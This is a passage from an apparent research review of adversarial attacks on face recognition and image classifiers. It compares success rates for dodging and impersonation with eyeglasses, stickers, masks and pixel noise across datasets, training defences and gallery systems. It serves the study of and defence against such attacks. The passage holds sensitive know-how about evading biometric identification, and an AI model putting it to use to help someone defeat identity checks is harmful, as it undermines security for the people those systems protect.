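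Indirect evidence suggests that larger samples would show differences between demographic groups. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes how, even without an attack, groups differ in how often a system mistakes two people for the same person and in how similar it rates strangers. If a network rates strangers in one group as more similar, attackers in that group start closer to their victims, and the results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that they would succeed more often. The network might therefore protect that group less well against impersonation, even if its average success rate under attack looked acceptable.

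Direct measurements are scarce. *FairDeFace* (2025), a framework for testing methods that hide a person's identity in photographs, measures the gap in success rates between demographic groups. It identifies only one earlier study of fairness in such methods, and that study covered only how well they protect privacy. Both studies are concerned with people who use dodging to protect their privacy, who are worse off if it works less well for their group, whereas an operator wants dodging to fail.

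### Which wrong name comes up

If a dodging attack pushes a face across the nearest boundary, the classifier should usually give the name of a person who looks similar. The dodging results of Sharif and colleagues can't confirm this, because they include the probability of the correct person but not the wrong names that the classifier gave. The best available test uses digits and objects instead of faces.

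Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, trained networks on attacked pictures from six collections. They recorded how often the networks still classified each class correctly under attack, and which wrong classes the networks chose otherwise. The networks mostly confused similar classes, such as 6 and 8 in SVHN, a collection of house numbers, and cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. On STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten categories, the network almost never took a dog for a truck. The confusions were also roughly symmetrical, so a network that often took cats for dogs also often took dogs for cats. The margin formula predicts this symmetry for embeddings that lie on their own weight vectors, because the angle between two vectors is the same in either direction.

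Classes with close neighbours also tended to be less robust to attack. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with standard adversarial training had an overall accuracy of 52.1% under projected gradient descent, but its accuracy on individual classes ranged from 25.3% to 71.6%.

| Class | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Cat | 25.3% |
| Deer | 36.7% |
| Dog | 38.6% |
| Bird | 39.1% |
| Frog | 57.4% |
| Horse | 59.5% |
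| Ship | 63.1% |
| Airplane | 63.8% |
| Truck | 66.8% |
| Automobile | 71.6% |

Tian and colleagues repeated the test with five attacks and four defences. Cats were the weakest class and automobiles the strongest in all 20 combinations, which suggests that the pictures themselves cause much of the difference. On handwritten digits, the gap between the best and worst class was still 6 percentage points, even though overall accuracy under attack was above 95%. On ImageNet, the gap reached 80 points among the classes they plotted. They suspect that shared backgrounds make some classes easier to confuse, so what makes pictures similar for a network may include details that a person would ignore.

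Faces may follow the same pattern, but these experiments don't establish that. A class such as "cat" covers many animals, whereas each class in an identity classifier covers one person. The networks had also all received adversarial training, unlike most of the face classifiers in the eyeglass experiments. Researchers could easily check faces by recording the name that each dodging attack produces and seeing where it ranks among the person's nearest neighbours. Identical twins would be the hardest case, since the margin shrinks towards zero as the angle between two people does. Zhou and colleagues sorted victims by distance and Li and colleagues by group, but neither study tested twins.

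### What an average success rate hides

An average over random pairs measures how well a random attacker would do against a random target, but real attackers can often choose whom to impersonate. If a door opens for 100 people and an attacker can impersonate five of them every time and the other 95 never, the average success rate is 5%, but an attacker who knows which five to choose always gets in. A second door might have the same average because every attempt has a 5% chance, whoever the target is. Asking five people for additional proof of identity could solve most of the problem at the first door but would hardly help at the second.

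In the noise measurements of Li and colleagues, the number of steps needed ranged from 1.23 to 5.96 across individual pairs of attacker and target. Averages over all ten targets hide this variation, because they are similar for the four attackers (2.2, 2.2, 2.3 and 1.9 steps). The success rates reported by Kakizaki and Yoshida also varied widely from target to target.

Small random samples often miss the extreme pairs of attacker and target. A list of 143 people has 20,306 such pairs, and Sharif and colleagues tested 20 attackers on a list of that size. If 1% of the pairs were unusually easy or hard, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them 82% of the time.

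Average results can also hide how unevenly a better attack affects classes. Tian and colleagues modified projected gradient descent so that it did more damage to the weaker classes. Against one defence, the modified attack lowered overall accuracy by 10.3 points more than the ordinary attack did. Accuracy on deer fell by a further 24.9 points, from 47.9% to 23.0%, but on horses by only 3.6.

Results for each pair of people would go in a table with attackers in the rows and targets in the columns. Each cell would give the success rate, the number of photographs behind it, the smallest perturbation that worked and the angle between the two people before the attack. High success rates down a column would show that many people can impersonate that target, and high rates across a row would show that the attacker can impersonate many people. A single cell with a high rate would identify a pair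 that needs attention even if both people are otherwise safe. The angles would also show how well resemblance predicts success, which the experiments with printed glasses could not test.

For 2,622 people, a complete table would have almost 6.9 million cells. Researchers could calculate all the angles between weight vectors with little computation, then attack the closest pairs first. They would also need to attack a random sample of the rest, because a pair that is far apart in the embedding can still be close in pixels. The table would apply only to the network they attacked. When Li and colleagues showed 10,000 of their successful impersonations to a second network trained on the same faces, it misclassified most of them, but never as the intended target.

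## How do results on faces compare with those on digits and objects?

Much of the evidence on how the number and similarity of classes affect robustness comes from handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. That evidence is useful for faces only if identity classifiers fail in similar ways. The few researchers who have run the same attack on faces and on digits or objects found that undefended networks fail almost completely on all of them. After adversarial training, networks did better on faces than on objects, but the faces came from a small collection of photographs taken under controlled lighting.

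### One attack on faces, clothes and objects

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) provides a close comparison, although it is about whether training a network to resist attacks makes it easier to find out which pictures the network learned from. The researchers ran projected gradient descent against classifiers for three collections: the Extended Yale Face Database B, which covers 38 people; Fashion-MNIST, which shows ten kinds of clothing in the same format as the MNIST digits; and CIFAR-10. Any wrong answer counted as a success, so the attack on the faces was a dodging attack.

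| Collection | Classes | Picture size | Limit per value | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale faces | 38 | 168 × 192, grey | 8/255 | 98.25% | 2.92% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 28 × 28, grey | 0.1 | 92.18% | 4.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32, colour | 8/255 | 95.01% | 0% |

The face classifier named the right person in 15 of 514 test pictures under attack. All three results are so close to zero that the table can't show which task is easiest to attack. A much smaller perturbation might have been enough for one collection but not for another.

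The differences were clearer when the researchers trained the networks to resist attacks, which they did in three ways. Standard adversarial training uses only attacked pictures. A distributional version generates those pictures with a penalty on the size of the perturbation. A difference-based version trains on clean pictures and penalises the network when its output changes under attack.

| Training method | Yale faces | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
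|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 77.63% | 68.06% | 46.61% |
| Distributional | 55.06% | 51.61% | 25.92% |
| Difference-based | 83.85% | 72.40% | 46.50% |

These accuracies were measured under attack, with the same limits as before. Accuracy was highest on faces with every method, 29 to 37 points above CIFAR-10, even though the face classifier had almost four times as many classes. The lead over clothes was smaller, and under distributional training it was only 3.5 points. That difference could be due to chance, because with only 514 face pictures, each face result has a margin of error of about 3 to 4 points.

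With standard adversarial training, the gap between faces and objects appeared almost entirely on new pictures. The networks resisted the attack on 99% of their training pictures for faces, 97% for clothes and 96% for CIFAR-10, but their resistance fell much less on new faces than on new objects. With the other two methods, the networks already did much better on faces than on CIFAR-10 in the training pictures, resisting the attack on 83% against 41% with distributional training and 99% against 76% with the difference-based version.

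The Yale collection makes it easy for protection to carry over to new pictures. It has 64 frontal pictures of each person (a few of them corrupted), each under different lighting. The researchers trained on 50 per person and tested on the rest, so a test picture differed from the training pictures mainly in its lighting. In CIFAR-10, a test picture may show a dog the network has never seen, in an unfamiliar pose and against a different background. Web photographs of public figures also vary in pose, age and expression, so a classifier trained on them would probably have less of an advantage than one trained on the Yale faces.

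The networks differed too. The face network was small, with 8 to 64 channels per layer, while the CIFAR-10 network had 160 to 640.

#### A different order with provable training

The researchers also tried three training methods that make it possible to prove that no perturbation within the limit can change the answer. The true robust accuracy lies between the proven share and the accuracy under attack. The researchers left out CIFAR-10 because none of these methods scaled to the large network they used for it.

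| Training method | Yale faces, proven to under attack | Fashion-MNIST, proven to under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Duality-based | 68.87% to 83.66% | 61.45% to 65.36% |
| Abstract interpretation | 18.09% to 50.39% | 68.89% to 73.28% |
| Interval bounds | 36.77% to 69.68% | 74.17% to 78.44% |

Faces looked more robust with one training method, and clothes with the other two. The ranges for faces and clothes do not overlap in any row, so a stronger attack could not change the order on these test pictures. The training method therefore determines which collection looks more robust, even with the same two collections and limits.

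### Impersonation on four collections

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) tested the same defence against targeted attacks on the MNIST digits, 43 kinds of traffic sign, CIFAR-10, and the faces of 1,283 people from YouTube videos. The defence plants deliberate weak points, called trapdoors, in a network so that attacks converge on them and become easy to detect. The researchers used six attacks, including projected gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and aimed each at a chosen wrong label.

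Before any detection, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, at about the same rates on ordinary networks and on networks with trapdoors. The long list of faces clearly did not prevent impersonation, even though a random guess would hit the chosen person less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% for a chosen digit. As with the Yale faces, though, success rates this close to the maximum can't show which pictures needed the larger perturbation.

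The researchers also compared four ways to detect attacked pictures. The table gives the share of attacked pictures each one detected, averaged over the six attacks, when it wrongly flagged about 5% of clean pictures (up to 7.9% for MagNet).

| Detector | MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | YouTube faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 97% | 80% | 78% | 80% |
| MagNet | 94% | 95% | 93% | 95% |
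| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 92% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Trapdoors | 98% | 97% | 97% | 98% |

(The paper prints an average of 90% for feature squeezing on traffic signs, but the six rates behind it average 80%.)

The largest difference is between digits and everything else. Feature squeezing detects attacks by comparing the network's output for a picture with its output for a simplified copy, for example one with fewer colour levels. A digit is almost black and white, so simplifying it removes much of the perturbation and leaves the digit intact. Photographs of faces, signs and objects have many intermediate shades, and feature squeezing caught about a fifth fewer attacks on them than on digits. These rates apply to attackers who do not try to evade the detector.

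### Digits from a generator

Sharif and colleagues also applied the generator method from their 2019 eyeglass study to MNIST. Their digit classifier was trained on 55,000 images and was 99.48% accurate on clean test images. They trained ten generators, one for each digit, in much the same way as for the glasses.

The generators produced 600,000 pictures, and the classifier misclassified 8.34% of them. Some of the misclassified pictures were probably so malformed that a person couldn't read them either, so the researchers kept only the tenth that scored best on a combination of realism and the probability of the intended digit. This left 5,004 pictures.

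The 8.34% rate for digits and the 100% dodging rate for the same paper's eyeglasses measure different things. The eyeglass rate is the share of given photographs that the classifier misidentified. The digit generators had no starting picture, and the 8.34% is the share of their output that succeeded. An attacker could discard every failure and generate more, so a low rate hinders the attacker little. Sharif and colleagues write that a comparison with earlier attacks, which alter a given picture, would not be meaningful. The experiment shows that a generator can find errors on digits as well as on faces, but it does not show which are easier to attack.

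### How much change the usual limits allow

The same $\ell_\infty$ limit allows a longer perturbation in a larger picture. If a picture has $d$ values and each may change by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest possible $\ell_2$ length is

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d\,\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The square root of 3,072 is 55.4, and multiplying that by 8/255 gives 1.7. The table shows the same calculation for other common picture sizes, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1.

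| Picture | Values | Limit per value | Largest $\ell_2$ length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, as above | 784 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.7 |
| Yale face | 32,256 | 8/255 | 5.6 |
| Colour face, 96 × 96 | 27,648 | 8/255 | 5.2 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 |
| Colour face, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 8/255 | 12.2 |

Mądry and colleagues used a limit of 0.3 for digits, almost ten times the usual limit for photographs. This allows a perturbation with a length of up to 8.4, which is nearly the average distance of 9.25 that Sharif and colleagues measured between two MNIST training pictures of the same digit.

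Digits can tolerate a perturbation limit of 0.3 because most of their pixels are close to 0 or 1. A black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so a network can remove the perturbation by rounding every value to 0 or 1. Rounding the pixels of a face would destroy most of the detail that identifies the person. High robust accuracy on MNIST is therefore poor evidence about what a face classifier could achieve, even though the perturbation limit is larger for digits.

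#### Does a longer perturbation do more damage?

With the same limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value, a perturbation of a 224 × 224 face can have seven times the L2 norm of one of a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 picture. Whether this helps the attacker depends on how the network uses the extra pixels.

Take a score that is a weighted sum of the values, $w \cdot x$. The most damaging perturbation changes every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight, which changes the score by

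$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

Suppose someone enlarges a CIFAR-10 picture to 224 × 224 by replacing each pixel with 49 copies. If each original weight is divided equally among the 49 copies, the sum of the weights stays the same, and so does the damage, even though the perturbation is seven times as long. If the weights are instead equal in size across all the values and the $\ell_2$ length of $w$ stays fixed, the sum grows with $\sqrt{d}$ and the attack becomes seven times as damaging.

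Sun and colleagues enlarged and shrank pictures from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 and trained networks on each size. Robustness generally fell as the pictures grew. Enlarging a picture adds no information, so the networks apparently did not average the extra pixels in a way that would have made them harmless. Very small pictures also made the networks less robust against every attack except Carlini-Wagner, and the researchers suspect overfitting. None of the pictures showed faces, but the result suggests that the large inputs of face networks may make them easier to attack.

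Converting every limit to an $\ell_2$ length would not make the published success rates comparable, because perturbations of equal length can differ in effect depending on where they are in the picture. In the eyeglass attack with the tight colour limit, each value could change by up to 0.12. If the frames covered 6.5% of a 224 × 224 picture, as in 2016, the largest $\ell_2$ length was 11.9, almost the same as for the whole face at 8/255. The eyeglass attack achieved impersonation in at most 13% of attempts, while the whole-face attack of 2016 always succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 colour steps. The classifiers and the rules for counting success also differed.

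### Success rates from separate papers

Unrelated attacks on object and face classifiers have had success rates above 90%. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports six attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that succeeded on 95% to 100% of pictures. Kakizaki and Yoshida report more than 90% for faces with redrawn hair, make-up or glasses. The CIFAR-10 attacks counted as successful if the network gave any wrong label. The redrawn faces had to be identified as a chosen person, but the changes to them did not have to be small. Because of these differences, the rates do not show whether the object network or the face network was weaker.

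Attacks with the same success rate can also differ greatly in how well they evade detection. Among the six attacks on the CIFAR-10 network, both Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, succeeded 100% of the time. When the researchers added a simple detector that had no access to the network's internal layers, AutoAttack's success rate fell to 7% and Carlini-Wagner's to 54%.

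Changing the perturbation limit alone can affect results more than changing the dataset. The privacy paper includes three CIFAR-10 networks, each trained and attacked at a different limit.

| Limit per value | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 93.74% | 82.20% |
| 4/255 | 91.19% | 70.03% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 46.61% |

The results at the two ends of this table differ by 36 points, more than the 31-point difference between faces and CIFAR-10 with the same training method. If one paper had reported 77.63% for faces at 8/255 and another had reported 82.20% for objects at 2/255, a reader who compared only the percentages would have concluded that objects were safer.

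Errors on clean pictures also complicate the comparison. After standard adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 misclassified 12.75% of pictures before the attack, while the face network misclassified 3.31%. Among pictures that the networks had classified correctly, the attack caused errors on 47% for CIFAR-10, 25% for Fashion-MNIST and 20% for faces. Excluding the clean errors narrows the gap between CIFAR-10 and faces from 31 points to 27.

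#### Public rankings

For objects, a shared set of rules avoids many of these problems. RobustBench is a public ranking and library of networks trained to resist attacks. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) used 25 of its networks: 15 for CIFAR-10 and 6 for CIFAR-100, trained with a limit of 8/255, and 4 for ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255. It tested them on all 10,000 test pictures in each CIFAR collection and on a fixed selection of 5,000 from ImageNet. The limit and the pictures are therefore the same for all networks within a collection.

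Comparing scores across image collections is risky. The perturbation limit for ImageNet is half the CIFAR-10 limit per pixel value, but on a 224 × 224 picture it allows a perturbation three and a half times as long. An ImageNet network also has to distinguish 1,000 classes. We can't tell from a lower ImageNet score how much of the difficulty comes from each of these differences.

Research on faces has been less uniform. Vakhshiteh and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers evaluate attacks on many different datasets and target models, which makes it hard to quantify how robust face recognition is. They list ten common target networks, including DeepFace and ArcFace. RobFR, by Yang and colleagues, tested many face networks under common rules, but the task was to decide whether two pictures match, so its results cannot be used to rank classifiers that choose from a fixed list of names. A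 comparable ranking for identity classifiers would need an agreed list of people, a fixed set of photographs, and separate scores for dodging and impersonation.

The privacy paper's 46.61% for CIFAR-10 dates from 2019 and does not measure the best networks available now. It is useful here only because the same researchers attacked face classifiers in the same way.

### What sets face classifiers apart

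Researchers build many identity classifiers differently from digit and object classifiers. The identity classifiers often reuse a network pretrained on other faces, learn each new person from a few dozen pictures, and work on aligned images of faces, which all have the same basic layout. Each of these differences could affect robustness, but none of the comparisons above isolates its effect.

#### Pretrained features

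The Yale classifier was a small network trained on 1,900 pictures, whereas the eyeglass studies used large pretrained feature extractors. A shared extractor may have a weakness that an attacker can exploit for everybody. Sharif and colleagues tested this by training glasses on some people from the 143-person list and trying them on the others. With glasses trained on 100 people, ten pairs were enough for 92% of the remaining people to dodge the VGG classifier and 94% to dodge OpenFace. With glasses trained on only five people, five pairs were enough for more than half to dodge recognition.

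Such glasses probably exploit features that the network computes for every face, since they can't depend on where one person's decision boundary lies. The percentages are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best sets of glasses using the same photographs on which they measured success.

The choice of extractor also matters. In digital tests, glasses that dodged a VGG classifier also dodged the matching OpenFace classifier in 63% of attempts when the classifiers covered 10 people and 88% when they covered 143. Glasses that dodged OpenFace also dodged VGG in only 10% to 12% of attempts. Both classifiers in each pair covered the same people and used about 40 pictures of each, so the difference must come from the networks or how the researchers trained them. Some of the apparent transfer to OpenFace is ordinary error, since non-adversarial glasses sometimes fooled those classifiers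 too.

These results don't show that pretraining makes a classifier more vulnerable to attack than training it from scratch. Testing that would require attacking two classifiers with the same design and the same list of people, one pretrained on other faces and one not.

#### Few pictures per person

Sharif and colleagues trained their digit classifier on about 5,500 pictures per digit, more than 130 times as many as their face classifiers had per person. The smaller training sets do not necessarily make the face classifiers more fragile, because Sun and colleagues found that robustness dropped and later recovered as training sets grew. The recovery came earliest for MNIST, then for Fashion-MNIST, and latest for CIFAR-10.

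More complicated images apparently need more data before adding images helps. Where faces would fall in this order is unknown. The recovery is also open to doubt, because the gradients shrank towards zero as the networks became more confident. Sun and colleagues regard this as real robustness, but near-zero gradients can also make gradient-based attacks fail when harmful perturbations still exist.

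It isn't clear which pictures to count as training data for a pretrained face classifier. Its final stage may learn to recognize one person from 40 photographs, but the VGG feature extractor that supplies its input has already learned from 2.6 million photographs of other people.

#### Alignment and fine differences

Alignment could make face classifiers either harder or easier to attack. It removes variation in position and scale, which may help the network leave wider margins. But it also puts everyone's eyes in nearly the same place, so an attacker knows where a pair of glasses will appear in the network's input. This may be one reason the same glasses work for many people. MNIST digits are centred too, so alignment is a bigger difference between faces and CIFAR-10 photographs than between faces and digits.

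Faces also differ in finer details than ships and horses do, and a classifier that must respond to small details might be easier to mislead with small changes. The weakness of CIFAR-10 classifiers on cats and dogs fits this idea. The Yale results do not, since classifiers did better on the Yale faces than on CIFAR-10 with all three methods of adversarial training. The uniformity of the Yale photographs may have made up for the finer differences. Researchers could separate the two effects by training one network on people who look alike and another on people who don't, with the same number of pictures and variety of poses.

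### Perturbed faces that also mislead people

*Simultaneous Adversarial Training* (Liao, 2018) found that a large perturbation of a face can mislead a human viewer as well as the network. The task was to assign a face to one of eight age groups, not to identify the person.

Liao used Adience, a collection of 26,580 photographs of 2,284 people, and two networks trained first to recognise faces and then to estimate age. The attack took a small random step and then a single step along the gradient.

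| Limit per value | Accuracy, VGG16 | Accuracy, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.73% | 59.08% |
| 4/256 | 12.13% | 21.80% |
| 8/256 | 6.97% | 10.65% |
| 16/256 | 4.30% | 8.79% |
| 32/256 | 3.95% | 4.29% |

At 8/256, VGG16 and ResNet50 already did worse than a random choice among the eight age groups, which would be right 12.5% of the time. At 16/256, only 14% of VGG16's answers and 26% of ResNet50's were in the correct age group or one next to it.

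The examples that misled a human viewer came from larger perturbations. With a limit of 64/256, the network classified a child aged two or under as 60 or over, and Liao thought the altered face did look older. With a limit of 32/256, the network classified an adult aged 25 to 32 as a child aged four to six, and Liao thought the face looked younger. These limits are four to eight times the usual 8/255, and the noise is plainly visible.

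The evidence for an effect on people is thin. Liao relied on his own impression of a few example pictures and did not report a test with other viewers. He also presents the effect as a way that faces differ from objects, but did not show viewers objects with the same amount of noise. Age may be unusually easy to distort, because rough texture can resemble wrinkles and blotchy skin. Making one person look like another would require changing the features that people use to tell them apart.

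The closest evidence on identity is the online test by Kakizaki and Yoshida, in which 76.6% of judgements still matched the altered face to the original person. Kakizaki and Yoshida did not use noise or ask viewers whether they saw the target in the altered picture. If viewers did see the target, the attack would be more like an ordinary disguise than a failure peculiar to the network.

### Which differences are measured

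In direct comparisons, undefended classifiers for faces, digits or clothes, and objects all fail under strong digital attacks. After adversarial training, classifiers kept more correct answers on the Yale faces than on CIFAR-10. Whether they did better on faces or clothes depended on the training method. These results come from particular datasets and networks, so they don't show that faces are easier or harder to attack in general.

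Researchers still rely on experiments that varied several things at once to infer the effects of pretrained features, few pictures per person, alignment and fine differences between people. They infer any perceptual difference between perturbed faces and perturbed objects in the same way. A controlled experiment has tested the effect of picture size, but only on digits and objects.

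## Do the results hold for systems that match a face against a gallery?

Systems that match embeddings fail under the same kinds of attack as identity classifiers, and an attacker who has the network's weights can avoid being recognized almost every time. It is much less clear whether these systems are easier or harder to attack than classifiers, because the published comparisons disagree and some change the task as well as the system.

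### From scores to distances

A gallery system has no output for Beth that an attacker could raise, only a stored picture of her. Tong and colleagues therefore replace the classification loss with the distance between two embeddings. If $f$ computes the embedding and $g_c$ is the stored embedding of person $c$, the dodging and impersonation attacks solve

$$\max_{\delta}\; 1 - \cos\left(f(x+\delta), g_y\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\delta}\; 1 - \cos\left(f(x+\delta), g_t\right)$$

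under the same limits on $\delta$ as before. Each objective now involves only one stored picture. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so raising Beth's takes probability away from the others. An embedding, however, can move closer to Beth's while staying close to Anna's.

Whether a patch lets its wearer impersonate someone depends on how the system uses the similarities between pictures. Suppose that Anna wears one of the patches of Claudel and colleagues to pass as Beth, and that the system uses FaceNet and accepts similarities above 0.40. On the averages they measured, the patch raises the similarity of Anna's picture to Beth's from 0.18 to 0.48, but its similarity to her own is 0.69. A system that compares her picture only with Beth's would accept her as Beth, while one that picks the closest match from a gallery containing both women would identify her as Anna.

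| System | Result without the patch | Result with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one check against Beth's picture | Rejected | Accepted as Beth |
| Gallery search, Anna enrolled | Anna | Anna |
| Gallery search, Anna not enrolled | Nobody | Beth, if no one else is closer |

The same patch succeeds at a door where people give a name first, but fails in a gallery search that includes Anna. To be matched to the target in a search, the attacker also has to move the picture's embedding away from competing faces in the gallery. Claudel and colleagues include a term that pushes it away from the attacker's own embedding, but give this term half the weight of the one that pulls it towards the target.

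To dodge the one-to-one check, Anna only has to get her score below 0.40. To dodge a search without a threshold, she has to get it below the score of the closest other person, which might be 0.30 in a small gallery and 0.50 in a large one.

### Adding people to the gallery

Enrolling somebody in a gallery doesn't change the network or any existing similarities. The argument about Cora therefore holds exactly for a gallery search, whereas retraining makes it uncertain for a classifier. Each new person can only make dodging easier and impersonating one chosen person harder. Each addition also helps an attacker who would accept any enrolled identity. A one-to-one check isn't affected, because it uses only one stored picture.

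The operator may have to change the threshold for a larger gallery. Tong and colleagues set theirs to accept one in a thousand pairs of faces from different people. If comparisons were independent, someone outside a gallery of 100 people would match at least one of them about 10% of the time. This would happen 63% of the time with 1,000 people, and almost always with the 5,749 people in LFW. To keep the chance of any false match at one in a thousand with 1,000 people, the operator would need a threshold that accepts only about one in a million pairs of faces from different people. A stricter threshold changes the dodging and impersonation rates in the same directions as a larger gallery does.

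None of the studies in this section measured the effect of gallery size. The infrared systems of Cohen and Sharif had galleries of 10 to 361 people, but the networks also differed in their training. A direct test would take little work, since researchers could attack a set of photographs once and then match the resulting images against larger and larger galleries.

### Five systems and four attacks

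Tong and colleagues tested five publicly available networks: VGGFace, FaceNet, and three versions of ArcFace with 18, 50 and 101 layers. For the closed-set tests, they gave each network a new final layer for 100 people and trained it on 150 pictures of each person. For the open-set tests, they used the original networks and compared each of 100 frontal photographs from LFW with one other photograph of the same person.

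They attacked these systems in four ways:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD) changed the whole picture by at most 8/255 per value.
- The eyeglass attack changed only the frames, as in the work of Sharif and colleagues.
- The sticker attack covered the forehead and both cheeks, about 20% of the picture.
- The mask attack placed a grid of 8 by 16 coloured squares on a face mask, because cloth can't hold finer detail.

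The last three attacks could use any colours. The researchers simulated them all digitally and did not print or wear anything, so the results are probably better than an attacker would achieve in front of a camera.

They also varied what the attacker knew. An attacker who didn't know the architecture, the training pictures or both had to compute the attack on a substitute network and rely on it transferring to the target. When the architecture was unknown, the substitute combined the other four architectures. Combining them and smoothing the direction of the steps raised PGD's dodging rate on the closed-set ArcFace50 from 35% to 90%, but hardly improved the sticker attack.

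The table gives closed-set success rates, averaged over the five systems.

| Goal | Attack | Knows neither | Knows training pictures | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging | PGD | 75.6% | 78.8% | 91.4% | 97.8% |
| Dodging | Eyeglasses | 10.8% | 13.0% | 54.8% | 99.2% |
| Dodging | Stickers | 2.2% | 2.6% | 39.6% | 97.4% |
| Dodging | Mask | 27.6% | 35.8% | 67.6% | 99.6% |
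| Impersonation | PGD | 15.8% | 21.8% | 58.2% | 96.6% |
| Impersonation | Eyeglasses | 0.8% | 0.8% | 8.4% | 81.6% |
| Impersonation | Stickers | 0.2% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.4% |
| Impersonation | Mask | 0.6% | 0.8% | 7.2% | 81.8% |

When the attacker didn't know the architecture, impersonation with glasses, stickers or a mask succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on any system. A few of these successes could be accidents, since about one in a hundred random mistakes would match the chosen target. Success rates also differed greatly between networks, which the averages don't show. When the attacker knew only the architecture, dodging with stickers succeeded in 92% of attempts against FaceNet and 8% against ArcFace101.

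### Is the architecture more useful than the training data?

Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture helps an attacker far more than knowing the training data. This was true for 19 of the 20 combinations of system and attack in the closed-set dodging tests. The exception was PGD on ArcFace50, where the attack succeeded 90% of the time when the attacker knew the training data and 81% when the attacker knew the architecture.

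However, "training data" in these tests means the 15,000 pictures used to train the 100-person classifiers, not the much larger collections on which the networks first learned to recognise faces. Each classifier started from the weights of the corresponding open-set network. If the researchers built their substitutes the same way, an attacker who knew the architecture also started from the same pretrained weights, which would account for some of the apparent benefit of knowing the architecture. An attacker who knew neither the architecture nor the training data still had other photographs of the same 100 people.

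The open-set tests are a better comparison. Tong and colleagues trained a second FaceNet on a different collection of faces, and PGD attacks computed on it worked against the original 94% of the time. PGD attacks transferred only about half the time between the ArcFace networks, which shared a training collection but differed in depth. This supports the finding for PGD, although the FaceNet result comes from a single pair of models. Sticker attacks transferred poorly for both FaceNet and ArcFace, while mask attacks transferred similarly well for both.

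For an operator, this suggests that keeping training pictures secret gives little protection if the system uses a well-known public network.

### Are open-set systems more vulnerable?

Tong and colleagues also conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones. Part of their evidence comes from dodging attacks on two of the systems, in which the attacker knew neither the architecture nor the training data.

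| Attack | VGGFace, closed-set | VGGFace, open-set | FaceNet, closed-set | FaceNet, open-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 40% | 26% | 83% | 55% |
| Eyeglasses | 23% | 79% | 13% | 54% |
| Stickers | 5% | 56% | 1% | 13% |
| Mask | 26% | 67% | 30% | 62% |

The open-set systems did much worse against the three attacks that cover part of the face, but better against PGD. The general claim is therefore too broad even for these two systems.

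More evidence comes from universal attacks, in which several photographs share one perturbation. The attacker maximises the lowest loss in the group, so the perturbation has to work on the most resistant picture too. For groups of 20 pictures, the average dodging rates over all five systems were:

| Attack | Closed-set | Open-set |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10% | 38% |
| Eyeglasses | 20% | 79% |
| Stickers | 14% | 77% |
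| Mask | 71% | 97% |

Open-set systems had the higher attack success rate in 18 of the 20 individual comparisons. One of the two exceptions is a 0% rate for stickers on the open-set ArcFace50, which looks like a misprint because the rate was 100% for groups of ten. When each picture had its own perturbation and the attacker knew everything, nearly all attacks succeeded in both settings, so those results don't show which is more vulnerable.

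The main problem with the comparison is that the two settings involve different tasks. The closed-set systems named a person from a list of 100, and a dodge succeeded only if another name came first. The open-set systems decided whether two photographs showed the same person, and a dodge succeeded if the similarity fell below a strict threshold. A picture that resembles nobody in particular is therefore enough to dodge an open-set system, even though a closed-set system may still rank the right person first.

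Covering part of a face may lower the similarity whatever the covering's colours. This would fit the first table, where PGD, which covers nothing, was the only attack that worked less well on the open-set systems. It can't be the whole explanation, because a shared PGD perturbation was more effective on four of the five open-set systems. Tong and colleagues give no rates for plain masks or blank stickers, so the share of the effect that comes from the attack is unknown.

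The closed-set classifiers were also trained on 150 pictures of each person, while the open-set systems had a single picture for comparison. The claim is mostly about dodging. Tong and colleagues found that transferred impersonations with glasses, stickers or masks usually had success rates below 10% against open-set systems.

### The same network as a classifier and as a gallery search

In two studies of stickers, the system has to name the person in both settings, so the task does not change. Wei, Guo and Yu (2021), in *Adversarial Sticker*, used ordinary cartoon stickers and searched only for the position and angle at which a sticker fools the network. The stickers could not cover the eyes or mouth. The attacker saw the system's scores but not its weights, and successful attacks took several hundred queries on average.

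The attacks were tested on two versions of FaceNet, one with a trained final layer and one that instead searches a gallery for the most similar face, and on a commercial recognition service. The galleries covered 5,749 people from LFW or 8,192 from CelebA. Each test used 1,000 photographs that both versions of FaceNet had recognised correctly. The table shows averages over three stickers.

| Photographs | Goal | FaceNet classifier | FaceNet gallery search | Commercial service |
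|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Dodging | 71% | 45% | 41% |
| CelebA | Dodging | 79% | 74% | 45% |
| LFW | Impersonation | 49% | 44% | 35% |
| CelebA | Impersonation | 48% | 57% | 39% |

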